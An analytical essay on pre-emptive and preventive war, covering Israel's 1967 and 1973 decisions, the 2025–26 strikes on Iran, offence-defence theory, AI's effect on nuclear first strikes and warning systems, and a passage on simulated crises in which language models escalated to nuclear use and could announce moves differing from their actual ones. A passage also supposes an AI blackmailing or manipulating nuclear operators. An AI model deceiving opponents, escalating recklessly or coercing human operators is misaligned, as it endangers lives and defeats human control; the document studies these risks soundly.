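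Early on 6 October the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for full mobilisation of about 200,000 troops and for air strikes on Syrian airfields and anti-aircraft missiles that afternoon. Dayan wanted to call up only about 50,000 and opposed a first strike. He feared that if Israel mobilised fully, the Arabs could claim they had felt threatened and pre-empted an Israeli attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved between 100,000 and 120,000 troops but rejected a strike, saying, "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody."

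American help mattered most to Israel, which expected to need weapons during the war and diplomatic support after it. The United States was not convinced that an attack was coming, and if Israel had struck first, it could not have proved that one was. Israel's government also still had some doubt, but RAND thinks this influenced it less than the fear of an angry American reaction.

Israel could wait more safely in 1973 than in 1967 because the territory it had captured in the earlier war, including the whole Sinai, put the Egyptian army far from its cities. In Schelling's terms, holding back while the rival attacked had become less disastrous, so Israel did not need to strike first even if it was nearly certain of an attack.

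Waiting did considerable military harm to Israel, whose air force had based its plans on striking first. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal and dug in under the protection of their missiles, while the Syrians retook part of the Golan Heights. Israel eventually drove both armies back, but more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died, compared with fewer than 1,000 in 1967. RAND concludes that waiting made the war longer and bloodier for Israel, although it doubts that a strike that morning would clearly have changed the war's course. Israel also had very little time left to strike first. Its leaders had come to understand "before dark" as six o'clock, but the attack began at about two, around the time Elazar's aircraft would have been striking.

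RAND judges Israel's decision not to strike first in 1973 sensible, given how much Israel needed the United States and how limited the Arab aims were. Israeli voters were angry, but mostly about the intelligence failure, and Meir resigned within months. The memory of 1973 still influenced Israeli leaders when they considered bombing Osirak in 1981, which suggests that a government harmed by waiting in one crisis can be readier to strike in a later one.

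### The Israeli strikes on Iran, June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, scientists and military sites. The United States also struck the nuclear programme, and the war lasted 12 days. On the last day, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed the threat of annihilation by nuclear weapons and by 20,000 ballistic missiles. He said Israel would "soon" have faced that danger if it had not attacked.

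How soon Iran could have a bomb depended on decisions it had not visibly made. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that before the strikes Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and probably built warheads within six months. It finds no evidence that Iran was doing so. Even a government that feared the worst could therefore expect a bomb to be some months away, and Iran would still have had to decide to use it.

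Israel gained a great deal from surprise, but a preventive attack can also benefit from surprise, and we lack evidence that Israel expected Iran to attack within weeks. According to the Noon Post, the political scientist Stacie Goddard observes that Israeli leaders routinely call their strikes pre-emptive when they often look more like preventive war. Netanyahu used the term again a year later. *Netanyahu: If Iran Resumes Attacks We Will Respond Forcefully* (2026), from the financial news service MNI, quotes him describing a "historic preemptive strike against Iran's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons". That description is close to the definition of a preventive strike.

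### The US-Israeli war on Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and other places in five Gulf states, according to Just Security, a law and security policy website. DW's *What will war on Iran mean for Israel?* (2026) reports that Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced a "preemptive strike" to remove threats to Israel. The US government gave several inconsistent explanations for the attack over the next few days.

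On the day of the attack, American officials told reporters that there were signs Iran might strike US forces, "perhaps preemptively". If that was true, each side was preparing to attack because it expected the other to, as in Schelling's story of the burglar. But the next day, officials acknowledged to congressional staff that no intelligence suggested Iran planned to attack American forces first, as Stewart and Pamuk of Reuters report in *Pentagon tells Congress no sign that Iran was going to attack US first*. The officials maintained that Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported were an imminent threat, but this describes Iran's capabilities more than its immediate plans.

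On 2 March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, offered a different argument, quoted in Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026). He said the administration knew that Israel was going to attack and that Iran would respond by striking American forces, and that the United States would have suffered more casualties if it had waited. This argument has the form of pre-emption, because it includes an attack expected within days and a benefit from moving first, but the expected attack was retaliation for one by Israel, an American ally.

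Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) tests the argument with a hypothetical case. Isabella threatens to attack Ira, and Ira threatens to shoot Usa if Isabella attacks. Usa may have some reason to shoot Ira first if she is a bystander, but if she has been planning the attack with Isabella, she can avoid the danger by calling it off. The article is about law, but the same reasoning applies to the war's causes. The United States and Israel had planned the operation together for months, so the expected Iranian strike resulted from their decision to go to war and cannot also explain it.

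Rubio's reasoning fits what RAND calls "operational preemption", which means hitting an enemy's forces before they can act in a conflict already under way. It could explain why the Americans did not let Israel go first and why they wanted to destroy missiles early. Rubio also gave a preventive motive for the war itself. According to All Israel News' *Secretary Rubio*, he said that Iran would soon have so many weapons that it would cross a "line of immunity", and that the operation "had to happen, no matter what".

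President Trump contradicted Rubio the next day. In the Senate Democrats' *Transcript* (2026) of a meeting with the German chancellor, Trump said that the Iranians "were going to attack first" and that he might have forced Israel's hand. This claim is harder to dismiss, because if Trump sincerely expected an attack within days and ordered the war for that reason, it was pre-emptive, whatever the intelligence showed.

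The evidence for that is thin. Trump called it his opinion, and based it on how negotiations were going and on missiles that had long been aimed at Iran's neighbours. Two days before the war, American and Iranian negotiators had met in Geneva. The Arms Control Association reports that Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said a deal was within reach, and that the two sides had planned technical talks for the following week. It also reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, answered "no" when asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from building a bomb.

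The timing also has explanations that do not depend on an expected Iranian attack. An official told the Associated Press that several factors had created a "golden opportunity" to kill much of Iran's leadership (Arab News, *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran*, 2026). Such an opportunity gives an attacker a first-strike advantage, but it can tempt even a government that does not expect to be attacked.

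Secret evidence could still change this assessment. Corn and Kittrie (2026), two law professors who dispute the critics' view of the war, note that the administration might struggle to answer doubts about the nuclear threat without releasing classified information. But the government later stopped using an imminent attack to justify the war. In a statement on 21 April, reproduced as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the State Department's legal adviser disclaimed any "theory of imminence" and argued that the United States and Israel had already been at war with Iran and that the June 2025 ceasefire was only a pause.

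If the legal adviser was right, the attack of 28 February did not start a war, pre-emptive or otherwise. Just Security disputes the adviser's view, noting that the US defence secretary had described the June ceasefire as the end of the 12-day war. Either way, a legal argument made seven weeks after the attack is weak evidence of what leaders believed in February.

Most specialists who have classified the war say it was not pre-emptive. Richard Haass, a former American diplomat quoted in Reason's *Yes, the Iran War Is a War of Choice, and a Bad One* (2026), calls it a war of choice against a threat that was at most "gathering" and manageable. The Arms Control Association calls the strikes preventive. Even a defence of the war published by the Hoover Institution describes it as a way to stop Iran from reaching a "point of no return" while force could still work with acceptable losses. Both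 supporters and critics describe a danger that was more than a few weeks away.

### How the count changes

The cases compare as follows:

| Attacker | Expected an attack within weeks? | Saw an advantage in striking first? | Did that drive the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Yes, by the end of July | Yes | The timing, but probably not the willingness to fight |
| China, 1950 | Doubtful | Yes | In part |
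| Israel, 1967 | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Israel, 1973 | Yes, within hours | Yes | No, Israel waited |
| Israel, 2025 | No good evidence | Yes | Probably not |
| United States and Israel, 2026 | American officials disagreed | Yes | Probably not |

All of these governments, including the one that held back, saw some advantage in striking first, so the presence of that belief does not reliably show whether a war was pre-emptive.

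Only the 1967 war qualifies under a strict test, which requires clear evidence that fear of an imminent attack was the main reason for war. That is just over 1 per cent of Lindley's 79 major wars. The strict test excludes the First World War, on which Van Evera's point about severity rested. Counting all three of Reiter's cases requires a looser test. Under that test, fear can determine the timing of a war that leaders had other reasons to fight, and China's worry about a hostile army on its border counts as fear of an early attack.

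Dropping the requirement that the threat be imminent makes a much bigger difference. Both attacks on Iran would then count, and so would Osirak if it had led to a war. Lindley in effect dropped the requirement by counting pre-emptive and preventive wars together. He also found that their combined share of major wars rose from 15–18 per cent in 1815–1900 to 30–39 per cent after 1945, but the increase may consist entirely of preventive wars.

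The Office of Net Assessment report argues that scholars also undercount pre-emptive attacks because they do not like to credit dictators with real fear or to admit that democracies plan to strike first. One of its examples is the spread of the Second World War to Scandinavia. In April 1940 Germany invaded Norway just as Britain was mining Norwegian waters and preparing to land troops. Each side wanted to get there first, but Britain and Germany had already been at war for seven months. Including such campaigns would raise the count of pre-emptive attacks without showing that fear often turns peace into war.

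## Whether a stronger offence makes a first strike more likely

Many scholars think first-strike advantages grow when technology makes attack easier, in which case periods of strong offence should see more first strikes. This link needs explaining, because easy conquest helps an attacker whether it moves first or second. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, explains it with force ratios. Suppose a state is outnumbered two to one, but a surprise attack would destroy enough of its rival's army to reverse that ratio. If conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the surprise attack. If it requires only a 1.5-to-one advantage, the surprise attack determines which state conquers the other.

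### Jervis's four situations

Jervis made the broader argument in his 1978 article on the security dilemma. He thought the severity of the dilemma depended on two things. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. The other is whether a state's neighbours can tell the arms it needs for defence from those it would need for attack. Together they produce four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
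|---|---|---|
| **Arms for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states can often all be safe enough |
| **Arms for attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Strong offence is most dangerous when offensive and defensive weapons cannot be told apart. A peaceful state then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and may find that attacking is the best way to protect what it has. Jervis knew of no perfect example of this situation but thought Europe before 1914 came close. The nuclear equivalent would be two sides that each relied on vulnerable weapons aimed at the other's vulnerable weapons.

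When offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart but defence has the advantage, states alarm each other less than they would if offence had it. Jervis thought this was true for most of history, because fortresses made attack hard but the armies that supported them could also invade a neighbour. In these conditions, a state doesn't have to respond quickly to a neighbour's new weapons and can offset them with a smaller force of its own.

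When arms for attack look different from arms for defence, a peaceful state can watch for them and wait. If offence has the advantage, aggression may still be easy, but the aggressor gives warning by acquiring these arms. Jervis's nuclear example is a world in which both sides keep their missiles in submarines and are very good at hunting submarines. Either side could show restraint by leaving the other's submarines alone. Jervis doubted that this restraint would last, because a government that knows its own intentions are peaceful may not believe that its submarine hunters frighten anyone.

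A nuclear world is safest when each side keeps its missiles on submarines the other cannot find. Neither side's missiles can then destroy the other's submarines, so neither gains by firing first or needs to match the other's numbers.

Jervis argues that the pressure to pre-empt comes from an offensive advantage. A state that fears attack but trusts its defences does better to wait behind them than to waste its forces by attacking first. Where offence is strong, leaders expect wars to be short, so they feel unable to wait for clear proof that a rival is arming. If wars are also frequent, leaders become quicker to read ambiguous evidence as a sign of hostility.

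### Belief in easy conquest

Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, and on ancient China and the United States. For Europe he estimated whether military and diplomatic conditions favoured attackers or defenders in each period, what leaders believed about this, and how much the great powers fought:

| Period | Conditions favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
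|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Attackers | High |
| 1919–45 | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera finds that war depends more on whether leaders believe the offence is strong than on whether it is. His evidence is the "cult of the offensive" of 1890–1918, when leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Leaders had made similar mistakes before. When France went to war with Austria and Prussia in 1792, all three thought their enemies were close to collapse, and one Prussian leader advised his officers not to buy too many horses because the war would be over by autumn. Van Evera also finds that states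 which thought themselves both vulnerable to attack and able to expand, above all Prussia and later Germany, started more wars than others.

Van Evera estimated the scores himself, already knowing how much war had occurred in each period. The comparison also relies heavily on one period, 1890–1918. Leaders supposedly believed throughout it that conquest was easy, but the First World War began only after 24 years.

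Van Evera's evidence is also weaker for pre-emption than for expansion. He lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war, including larger first-strike advantages, but he could trace only two of them through the whole European record. In both, states expand, either because territory is easy to take or because they feel unsafe without it. He had only scattered evidence on first-strike advantages. His table could therefore be right about war in general even if easy conquest seldom led states to pre-empt.

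### Fearon's challenge

In his 1997 draft, Fearon compares longer periods and gets the opposite result. He first explains why the balance between offence and defence is hard to measure. Nineteenth-century armies, for example, acquired railways, which helped them move, and faster-firing rifles, which helped defenders stop them. There is no obvious way to add up such changes across all weapons and all states, so Fearon judges the balance by how wars went. He counts defence as strong when wars were long and indecisive, and offence as strong when wars between roughly equal opponents were short and ended in crushing victories.

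By this measure, defence was strong between 1648 and 1789. Improved fortresses made it hard to hold territory without taking the towns in it, and an army that marched past a fortress left its supplies exposed. Many generals thought themselves lucky to complete one or two sieges in a year. Frederick the Great complained that even great successes brought a prince no more than a small frontier town, or land that would not pay the interest on the cost of the campaign. Napoleon's mass armies ended this kind of war. Using a list of wars that Levy compiled, Fearon finds:

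| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average great-power deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

War between great powers was more than three times as frequent when defence was strong. Fearon does accept two pieces of evidence for the usual theory that a stronger offence makes war more likely. Great powers have not fought each other since they acquired nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Also, 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or states separated by less than 150 miles of water, where attacking is easier. But he thinks changes in conventional weapons have not had the effect that Jervis and Van Evera expected.

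His explanation is that strong offence makes defeat more complete. Suppose a ruler cares more about keeping the last piece of territory than about gaining another, so that holding a share *x* of the region is worth √*x*. If war brings total victory or total defeat with equal probability, it is worth 0.5 to the ruler, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. Now suppose defence is stronger, so that total victory, total defeat and a stalemate that leaves the ruler with half the region are equally likely. War is then worth 0.57, the same as holding 32 per cent for certain. The ruler therefore demands more to stay at peace when defence is strong, because war is less risky.

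If the rival feels the same way, the bargaining range runs from 25 to 75 per cent of the region when offence is strong, but only from 32 to 68 per cent when defence is strong. The calculation leaves out any gain from striking first, and such a gain would narrow the range.

Rulers had more to lose from war after Napoleon. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975 in which 19 per cent of regimes that went to war fell violently during the war or within three years, as did 44 per cent of regimes that lost a war they had started. Major powers also seem to have become more selective about the wars they started. They won slightly more than half of those they started before 1800, and nearly three-quarters of those they started in the nineteenth century.

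Van Evera replies that Fearon's argument is sound in theory, but that very few policymakers have ever argued for caution because offence was strong. That counts against the argument, though a ruler who never seriously considers a war leaves few papers explaining why. Fearon also offers a second reason for the nineteenth-century peace. After the Revolution, monarchs had to claim that they ruled for the good of the nation, so a costly war could bring demands for reform even if no foreign army reached the capital. His figures cannot show how much of the peace each explanation accounts for.

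### Whether diplomacy counts as defence

Part of the disagreement comes from what each scholar counts as strengthening offence or defence. Van Evera treats alliances, and the readiness of neutral states to help the weaker side, as part of the strength of the defence. He classes 1856 to 1871 as a period of strong offence largely because Britain withdrew from European affairs, which gave Prussia and others a freer hand. Fearon objects that this definition makes the theory nearly circular, since it comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to avoid it. The definition may also hide a peaceful effect of strong offence. If leaders form alliances because they fear new weapons, the weapons have helped to keep the peace, but Van Evera would credit the defence.

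Fearon is right that a theory about technology should be tested on technology, but leaving out diplomacy does not ruin Van Evera's case. On military conditions alone, Van Evera still scores 1792–1815 and 1919–45 as good for attackers and 1815–56 as good for defenders. The 1815–56 period matters most to the dispute. Van Evera argues that conquest became hard again because mass armies disappeared after 1815. Fearon replies that governments still knew how to raise them, and that if every state keeps a small army, the first to raise a large one gains a great advantage.

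Fearon looks at how wars ended and Van Evera at how easy conquest was, or seemed, but neither measures how much better a state did by moving first. Fearon suggests that strong offence could have helped leaders avoid a great war for decades, because they feared total defeat, and then pushed them towards one in July 1914, because they believed in the advantage of striking first. If so, strong offence may make governments slower to enter a crisis but more likely to attack once they are in one.

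### What a disarming strike would need

Nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities without first defeating each other's armies, so the first-strike advantage between them depends mainly on whether an attack could destroy the other side's second-strike force. Advanced AI might make this easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for how good the strike would have to be. Let π be the chance that it disarms the victim, *V* the attacker's gain if it does, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of the strike itself. Attacking beats an otherwise safe peace only if

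*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Suppose an attacker would lose 100 units from retaliation and 1 from carrying out the strike. With an even chance of success, a successful strike would have to gain it more than 102 to be worthwhile, which is more than it would lose if retaliation came. The required gain falls to about 12 at a 90 per cent chance of success and about 2 at 99 per cent. A first strike could therefore be tempting if it were nearly perfect, but almost no government would have a use for one that was only moderately good.

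Fearon doubts that AI could bring an attacker close to that level. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025), he argues that countermeasures would preserve second-strike forces even against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such forces might not survive.

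Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and might pinpoint every mobile launcher on land. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, likewise expect AI to make nuclear weapons much easier to locate. But an attacker would have to find all of these weapons at about the same time and destroy them before any could be fired. Bombers may be hidden or in the air, and some warheads may be in deep storage. Fearon points out that such a strike would take thousands of uncertain steps, that the hardware would have to work as intended, and that nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the strike's chance of success.

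A country that feared such a strike could make the search harder by adding decoys or by moving missile submarines to lakes inside its own territory, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon draws here on the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals from so many sensors may be a problem no computer could solve, however intelligent its software. That may be too strong, since a problem that is intractable in general can still have good approximate solutions in particular cases. Decoys are a more reliable obstacle to the search because they are cheap.

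A missile shield would have to stop whatever survived the first strike. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. This would remove the usual objection that the other side can overwhelm a shield by building more missiles. Fearon answers that missiles can change course unpredictably and travel with decoys, and that nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state could send them into harbours on underwater drones or smuggle them into the rival's cities in advance, as smugglers already do with drugs.

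These countermeasures would preserve retaliation, but some would also work very well in a surprise attack. Schelling wanted forces that could survive an attack but were poorly suited to starting a war. A bomb hidden in a rival's port can destroy the surrounding city without warning, and a government that found one would have good reason to think an attack was coming. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could create new dangers.

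An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that superintelligence could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command and control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that swarms of autonomous drones could attack command centres very quickly. But disabling communications would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were repaired. Sabotaging the weapons themselves might prevent retaliation for longer, but their owner could eventually replace them.

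The defences include disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes, which no hacker can steal from a computer. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run these systems. He adds that a country facing such an AI might have worse problems than the safety of its nuclear weapons.

### How well the countermeasures would hold

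Fearon examines disarming strikes and missile shields separately, but an attacker could use both. Suppose a country has 400 warheads. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of them would leave 40, and a shield that stopped 90 per cent of those would let through four. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue similarly in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that effective missile defence could make a first strike safe even if the strike did not destroy everything. Four warheads could still kill millions of people, which would deter most governments, and the attacker could not be sure that the strike or the shield would work that well. But AI would not need to make any one technology perfect to weaken deterrence.

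Another challenge to Fearon is that nobody can list in advance what a superintelligence would invent. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, including weapons nobody has yet imagined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that humans who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is probably the best argument against confidence in any particular countermeasure, because it would still apply if Fearon had answered every threat on his list.

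Fearon replies that if we assume AI can do anything that physics permits, we can no longer discuss policy sensibly. He thinks some limits will hold for any intelligence. If a general chooses a plan by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result beforehand without information it lacks. The same applies to a submarine captain who chooses a route at random, although randomness is little help if sensors can detect the submarine wherever it goes. The gorilla comparison shows that we should not rule out a disarming strike, but it gives no reason to think one is likely.

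Much depends on how quickly the offence improves. In the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, notes that the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build trust between their armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A country cannot redesign its submarine fleet that quickly, but its rival would also need time to build the sensors, interceptors and missiles that an AI had designed, and large factories are hard to hide. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for attacks that need a lot of new hardware, and weaker for a cyberattack, which might need very little. It also assumes a well-protected arsenal, and a country with a few exposed missiles has much less time and room for error.

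Fearon expects AI to help defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors would make them easier to hit. Both sides may also be more reluctant to start anything complicated if each suspects that the other has hacked its systems. But attack might become much easier for a time if a state could disable its rival's communications while keeping its own secure.

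### Why a mistaken belief could be enough

A government does not need a real ability to disarm its rival to be tempted to strike. It only has to believe in one. Suppose it wants nothing from a war but thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will attack, which would do damage *D*. Waiting then costs *qD* on average. Striking costs *I* + (1 − π)*D*, where π is now the government's own estimate of its chance of success. So it does better to strike if

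*q* > 1 − π + *I*/*D*

With the same costs as before, a government that gives its strike an even chance of success should attack only if it is more than 51 per cent sure that its rival will. If its advisers say that AI has located nearly all the rival's submarines, and it raises its estimate of success to 90 per cent, it should attack if it is more than 11 per cent sure that the rival will. The threshold depends on the government's estimate, so it would fall to 11 per cent even if the advisers were wrong and half the submarines were decoys.

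A government's belief that its own forces are vulnerable is by itself a poor reason to attack, because it does not make the rival any easier to disarm. But a government that fears losing its missiles may send them out of their bases or prepare to fire at the first warning. Its rival, which may know it cannot destroy those missiles, could then wonder why they are moving. Rendall and colleagues observe that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon agrees that reciprocal fear in a crisis is a more likely route to nuclear war than a planned attack by a leader who trusts a new technology.

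Ignorance of a real vulnerability can make a first strike less likely. Jervis thought leaders in the 1950s would have felt more pressure to strike first if they had understood how vulnerable their bombers were. With AI, governments may make the opposite mistake and believe they are vulnerable when they are not.

Fearon's point that nobody can test a disarming strike is therefore only partly reassuring. The uncertainty should discourage the attacker, but it also leaves the defender unsure whether its forces would survive and whether its rival is as doubtful as it should be. The defender can still act on these doubts by adding submarines or better-protected communications before a crisis, when its rival has more time to see that the changes are defensive.

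## Whether faster weapons and automated decisions raise the risk

A government can spend years making its submarines and communications safer, but in a crisis it may have only minutes to decide whether an attack is under way. Faster weapons and automated decisions could leave it less time to check a warning or negotiate, and increase the advantage of moving first. A secure second-strike force largely removes both the need to judge a warning quickly and the advantage of a nuclear first strike, but it does much less to preserve time for negotiation.

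### Which effects of speed a second-strike force removes

A short warning is most dangerous to a government that would lose its weapons by waiting. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under 15 minutes, compared with about half an hour for a land-based one. A government whose weapons would survive can wait to see whether anything explodes. But someone must also survive to order retaliation and be able to send the order. If a fast attack on the capital could prevent that, the government might feel it had to decide at once, even if all its submarines were safe at sea.

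The advantage of striking first depends on how fast the attack is compared with the victim's response. Bombers that need 15 minutes to take off would escape an attack that gave 30 minutes' warning but not one that gave ten. If automation cut their take-off time to eight minutes, they would escape the faster attack too, but the crews would have to leave on less evidence. Speed matters less in a nuclear war if the victim has a second-strike force, because the attacker will suffer retaliation however fast its missiles are. Such a force does not protect airfields, satellites or computer networks from a conventional attack or a cyberattack, so a fast first strike on them could still give the attacker a large advantage.

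Negotiation takes time because governments have to consult allies, draft offers and judge the replies. In 1967 Eshkol had more than two weeks to look for a diplomatic solution. If drones and cyberattacks could decide a border war within hours, a government might be losing before talks began. Its submarines would let it wait before using nuclear weapons, but they would not stop the fighting that had made it consider using them. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of AI in crises by the Washington think-tank CSIS, found that not knowing how a rival's algorithms work makes escalation more likely only once states are already fighting below the nuclear level.

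### How AI could make warnings more reliable

AI could reduce both errors in Schelling's warning model (missed attacks and false alarms) by comparing more signals than a human crew could and by recognising the kinds of faults and drills that caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980. It could also save time. If software did in one minute what takes analysts ten, a president would have nine more minutes to think, as long as nobody used that time to launch faster instead.

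How seriously a government should take a warning depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In 10,000 days there would be about one real attack and ten false alarms, so an alarm would have only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Other circumstances give very different results:

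| What the government sees | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm on an ordinary day | 9% |
| A second, independent sensor shows nothing | 0.5% |
| A second, independent sensor agrees | 99% |
| A second sensor agrees, but it repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 15% |
| One sensor gives an alarm in a crisis, when the chance of attack that day is 1 in 100 | 91% |

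If AI raised detection to 99 per cent and cut false alarms to one day in 10,000, a false alarm would occur about every 27 years instead of every three. An alarm on an ordinary day would then have an even chance of being real. Leaders would face far fewer alarms but have more reason to act on each one.

Nobody could confirm in advance how often a warning system would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. There has never been a large nuclear attack to test it against, and a false-alarm rate measured in quiet years may not hold in a crisis, when rivals move their forces in unfamiliar ways.

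### How AI could make warnings more dangerous

The fourth row of the table shows the danger of shared errors. If the same software interprets satellite and radar data, one mistake may appear in both. A government that thought the two sources were independent would be 99 per cent sure of an attack when it should be 15 per cent sure. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who wrote that using AI to combine many sources into one picture "may create false confidence" among leaders.

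People may also defer to automated systems. In 1979 and 1983, officers had some reason to distrust their computers. They would find it harder to distrust a system that had been right for 20 years, so they would be less likely to catch an eventual mistake. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. A leader who has five minutes to consider a thousand pages of analysis may have little choice but to accept the system's summary.

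Governments might decide in advance how their forces will respond to certain signals, and the effect would depend on which signal triggers the response. A plan to retaliate only after confirmed nuclear explosions could reduce the pressure to act early, because the government would no longer fear losing its chance to respond. But if the plan is to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war without anyone having decided to start one.

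Pre-delegation could also be dangerous even if it covered only alert levels and not launches. If each side's forces automatically went on higher alert when the other's did, Schelling's multiplier could operate in minutes. In 1983, such a rule would have overridden Perroots's advice not to raise the American alert.

Governments have some reason to accept these risks. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make nuclear threats more believable because it reduces human control. A state might therefore automate its threats if it worries that a rival doesn't believe them, even if it trusts its own leaders to respond.

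### What nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea.

Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons differ in how much they cover. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration made a similar commitment in May 2026. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed only the need for human control over the decision itself. A government could keep that narrower promise even if AI detected an attack, assessed it and recommended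 a response, leaving a president two minutes to approve. The broader promise also covers warning and advice, but it does not specify how much time the person must have to decide or what other evidence they must see.

Two months before the meeting with Biden, China declined to sign a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reports that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it. Russia said in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

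The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" is stricter than some of these statements. A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person has selected and authorised it. Someone who can only interrupt an automatic attack is "on the loop". Even under this definition, a person might approve whatever the machine proposes.

Outsiders cannot currently check whether states are keeping these promises. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Inspection would also face the problem Schelling found with warning systems, because an inspector might confirm that a launch requires two officers to turn keys but could not see their emergency orders. A government could also change its software after the inspector left.

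The promises may still have some effect at home. The US Congress stated in its defence legislation for 2025 that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Officials who oppose an automated system can appeal to that policy, although a rival has less reason to be reassured by it.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

If people keep the final decision, much may depend on the advice machines give them. Researchers have studied this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play war games. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

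The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne wrote seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest for minerals, a threat to a regime's survival and a feared first strike. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe by accident, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

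At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached the level of threats to destroy cities. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
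| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

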